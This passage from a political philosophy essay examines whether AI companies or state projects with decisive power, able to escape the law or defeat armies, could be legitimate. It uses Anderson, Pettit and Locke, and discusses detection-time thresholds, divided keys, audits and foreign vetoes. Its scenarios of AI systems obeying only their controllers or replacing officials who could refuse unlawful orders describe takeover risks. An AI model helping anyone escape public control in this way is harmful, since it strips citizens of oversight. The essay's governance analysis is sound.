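Anderson defines government as any authority that can give people orders and punish them for disobeying. It is *private government* if those in charge give the people under it no say in how it operates and treat its decisions as none of their business. Because this definition depends on a government's relation to the governed, a state can be private too. She regards the public character of modern democracies as an achievement that took centuries of struggle.

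Her argument undercuts the idea that law always limits private authority. American employers have such wide power partly because the law's default rule, employment at will, lets them fire people for any reason that a statute does not forbid. By her account, only about half of American workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty, so an employer who fires someone over a political post may be breaking no law.

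Economists often reply that workers agree to the job and can quit. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also discusses coverture, the old legal rule under which a wife lost her property and much of her freedom to her husband. Women consented to marry, and a right to divorce would have helped some of them, but consent to one husband could not justify a law that gave all husbands such power. By the same reasoning, if all AI companies hold power on the same terms, a customer's freedom to choose between them does not justify those terms.

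Yet Anderson is writing about employees, who take orders every day. A company that could disable the army might never give orders to anyone but its own staff. Until it did, most people would not be subjects of its government in Anderson's sense, though they would be dominated in Pettit's. If the company began telling officials what they were allowed to do and punishing them for refusing, it would be a government over them by her definition.

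Her remedy also depends on the state being stronger than the firm. She accepts that large firms need managers and some hierarchy, but rejects authority with so wide a reach and so little accountability. One cure is for the state to restrict what employers may do, which works for Ford but not for a firm that can ignore the restriction. Anderson therefore weakens the reply from existing law in its claim about ordinary companies, where it looked strongest, but does not address firms that the state cannot restrain.

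### Where a threshold would lie

On an intermediate view, being subject to law is usually enough for legitimacy, but not once a company could escape the law. Noahpinion gives the simplest argument for this view. If a private force can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws, protect the public or carry out what voters want. The state must therefore keep its monopoly on force, and a private company should not own AI that could defeat the state, just as it should not own a nuclear bomb.

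The first half of the view needs a qualification in light of Anderson's argument, because employment at will and coverture show that power can be unjust well below any such threshold. But a legislature can correct such injustices as long as it can make companies obey. Once a company crosses the threshold, the legislature can correct them only with the company's agreement.

Smith describes the threshold as the power to defeat the nation-state, but his own example implies a lower one. He acknowledges that a single nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but its owner could destroy a city before anyone could intervene. Federal law also allows Americans to own a tank with a working gun, given registration and official approval, so Smith is not quite right that they may not. The actual law supports his argument better, because it permits a weapon the army could deal with but forbids private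 ownership of a nuclear weapon.

A company has escaped the law once officials have no workable way of stopping it or of changing who controls it. An AI company would reach that point long before it had the power to win a war. Officials need to be able to change who controls a company because some institutions are too important to shut down. American regulators often close a failed bank on a Friday and have it open under a new owner on the Monday, so the bank cannot defy the state even though the public depends on it. An AI company that ran the country's cyber defences would be in the same position if officials could replace its management overnight and keep the systems working, but it would have escaped the law if the systems accepted commands only from the old management.

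Even that test does not say when officials have to act. Suppose a warning sign appears inside a company, and let *T* be the time from then until the company could escape the law. Officials can keep control only if

*T* > *d* + *j* + *a*,

where *d* is the time they take to find out, *j* the time to reach a judgement and *a* the time to carry it out. With invented figures of eight weeks, two weeks and two weeks, they need at least 12. If the company needs only ten, officials who wait for the sign will fail, although for most of those ten weeks the company could not have resisted a single police officer.

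Early information matters so much to this view because it shortens the total. On-site inspectors who cut *d* from eight weeks to one would bring the total down to five weeks. The delay also means that the public loses control of the company some time before the company has any power to resist, so a legislature that wanted to act at the threshold would have to set its legal limit well below that threshold. Nobody can measure *T* precisely, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

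### Who would judge

If the threshold moves with technology, somebody must decide when a company has reached it. The company knows the most but has the strongest reason to say it hasn't. The executive can act fastest, but the events of 2026 showed how officials with wide discretion can use a security power against a supplier they have quarrelled with. Congress has the best democratic claim to decide but would usually be too slow to rule on a single model. Judges are independent, but they tend to defer to the executive on national security and have no laboratories of their own.

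Locke faced a similar question when he asked who should judge whether a ruler had broken the people's trust, and he answered that the people should. That answer may work for a revolution, but it is hard to see how the public could judge a secret training run.

Pettit's work suggests dividing the task. He doubts that general laws can restrain a state whose powers are all held by one body, so he draws on the old republican idea of a mixed constitution, in which separate bodies check one another. For AI, Congress could write the criteria into a statute, independent evaluators could measure the model against them, officials could order a short halt, and a court could review the order within days. Each body would still make mistakes, but none could both set the threshold and declare that a company had crossed it.

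The tough-luck test is also useful for companies. A laboratory that had to stop because its model failed a published test applied to every developer would have little reason to see the decision as hostile, but it would have plenty of reason if it had to stop because a secretary disliked its chief executive.

Wrongly letting a model through is more serious than wrongly halting one, because there may be no chance to correct the mistake, while a company whose model is wrongly halted loses some weeks and perhaps its lead. This favours caution, but a government could use a long series of mistaken halts to take command of the whole industry. The halts should therefore expire unless a court or Congress renews them.

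### The same tests for a state project

If decisive AI is too dangerous for a company that could escape the law, the obvious alternative is to give it to the state. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes something similar for other reasons. Public bodies like the national laboratories would do the research under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. This division might incidentally spread power out. But the paper treats artificial general intelligence as fanciful, and it designs its agencies to provide a useful public service without considering how to contain a system that could overturn the government.

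A state project has a better initial claim to legitimacy than a company, because citizens choose its leaders and can challenge them through courts, a free press and a legislature. But those checks might not survive. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, describes a people whose benevolent despot protects them well from one another. They are still unfree, because nothing makes him continue. A President with decisive AI could become such a despot without amending the Constitution, because ignoring it would no longer require anyone's help.

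Governments have always been strong enough to crush most of their citizens, but they have been restrained partly by having to act through people. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Ordinary bureaucratic delays also limit how quickly a leader can act. Replacing the commanders and clerks with AI systems would remove both restraints.

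According to Forethought, other checks are already weak. Much of this work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to follow it. Companies often cannot monitor how agencies use their models because contracts forbid them to keep the data. In the United States, only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces, although such systems might one day command battalions.

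| Question | A company the state can compel | A company with decisive power | A state project with decisive AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the public change its rules? | Yes, through Congress | Only if the company agrees | Only if those in charge accept the result |
| Can a court stop it? | Yes | Only if the company agrees | Only if those in charge obey |
| Do the people subject to it choose who runs it? | No, but citizens choose its regulators | No | Citizens do, as long as elections count |
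| Who could refuse an unlawful order? | Staff, suppliers and officials | Few people, if AI has replaced the staff | Soldiers and officials, until AI replaces them |

The last two columns are uncomfortably similar. Locke mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions. Anyone who holds the threshold view should apply it to whoever controls the system, whether a company executive or a President.

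State and private control need not be equally bad, because a state project could have safeguards from the start. Forethought lists several. A board with members from different institutions could govern the project, outside auditors could inspect it, and its legal authority could lapse unless Congress renewed it. For weapons, Congress could limit how much autonomous force any one person may command and require several people to authorise its use. Automatic logs could alert a court or committee to suspicious behaviour. Congress could enact such rules through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass.

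Most of these safeguards have the same weakness as company law, because an auditor or a committee can do no more than complain if the people in charge ignore it. Rules that the machinery itself enforces are more promising. If a weapon will not fire without codes from three separate offices, a President acting alone cannot fire it. But someone has to build and maintain that lock, and the public would need good reason to believe that no one had left a way round it.

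This reasoning applies to private companies as well as governments. Congress could require a private laboratory to have an independent board, outside auditors and keys divided among several people, and a company under those constraints might no longer hold decisive power in practice. Pettit's demand concerns who controls the capability, and that need not be its owner.

### Foreign publics

So far, "the public" has meant the American public. But decisive AI in Virginia or California would also have power over people in Kenya and France, who cannot vote for its owners or its regulators. Congress's silence cannot count as their consent, because they were never represented there.

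Theories of legitimacy usually leave foreigners out because they can live outside the state's reach. Pettit asks what justifies a state's power over its own citizens, who have to live under it. He argues that a state does not have quite that power over foreign residents, who are formally free to go home. Someone who never came to the country would seem to have even less to complain about. But if a system could disable any army in the world, nobody would have a home outside its reach, and this reason for leaving foreigners out would no longer apply.

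Pettit sets two goals for the global order: everyone should belong to a people that controls its own state, and no people should live under the domination of another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. A French citizen could therefore object on the same ground to an American company with decisive power and to an American government project. Even excellent democratic control of the American government would not help her, because she would still live at the discretion of strangers, 340 million of them instead of a few.

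*The Domination of States* (2016), a reply to Pettit, takes up his observation that whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. If someone else dominated the French state, for example, French elections would lose much of their point, because the government that voters chose would have to ask for permission.

An objection to this is that nuclear powers could already destroy most countries that have no nuclear weapons, yet few people conclude that every nuclear state is illegitimate. But nuclear weapons are poorly suited to controlling another country's affairs, and several rival states have them. Most countries without them have also agreed by treaty to limits on themselves in return for promises from the nuclear powers. Decisive AI might be easier to use for control, and if one developer got far ahead, there would be no rival to balance it.

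Foreign publics could get some control without votes in American elections. A treaty could give their inspectors access to data centres, or require the consent of several governments before anyone used certain capabilities. Bostrom's idea that foreign governments might hold some of the keys to a company's data centres is a version of this. Allied countries could also build comparable systems of their own. This would protect them mainly by making the leader's power less than decisive, rather than by giving them rights over how it is used, and it would create more places where something could go wrong.

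Each of these has a drawback for Americans. A foreign veto that protects the French from Washington could also obstruct an American safety order. Many governments that would hold such a veto do not answer to their own people. A veto for a dictatorship would protect the dictator but give his subjects no more say over the AI.
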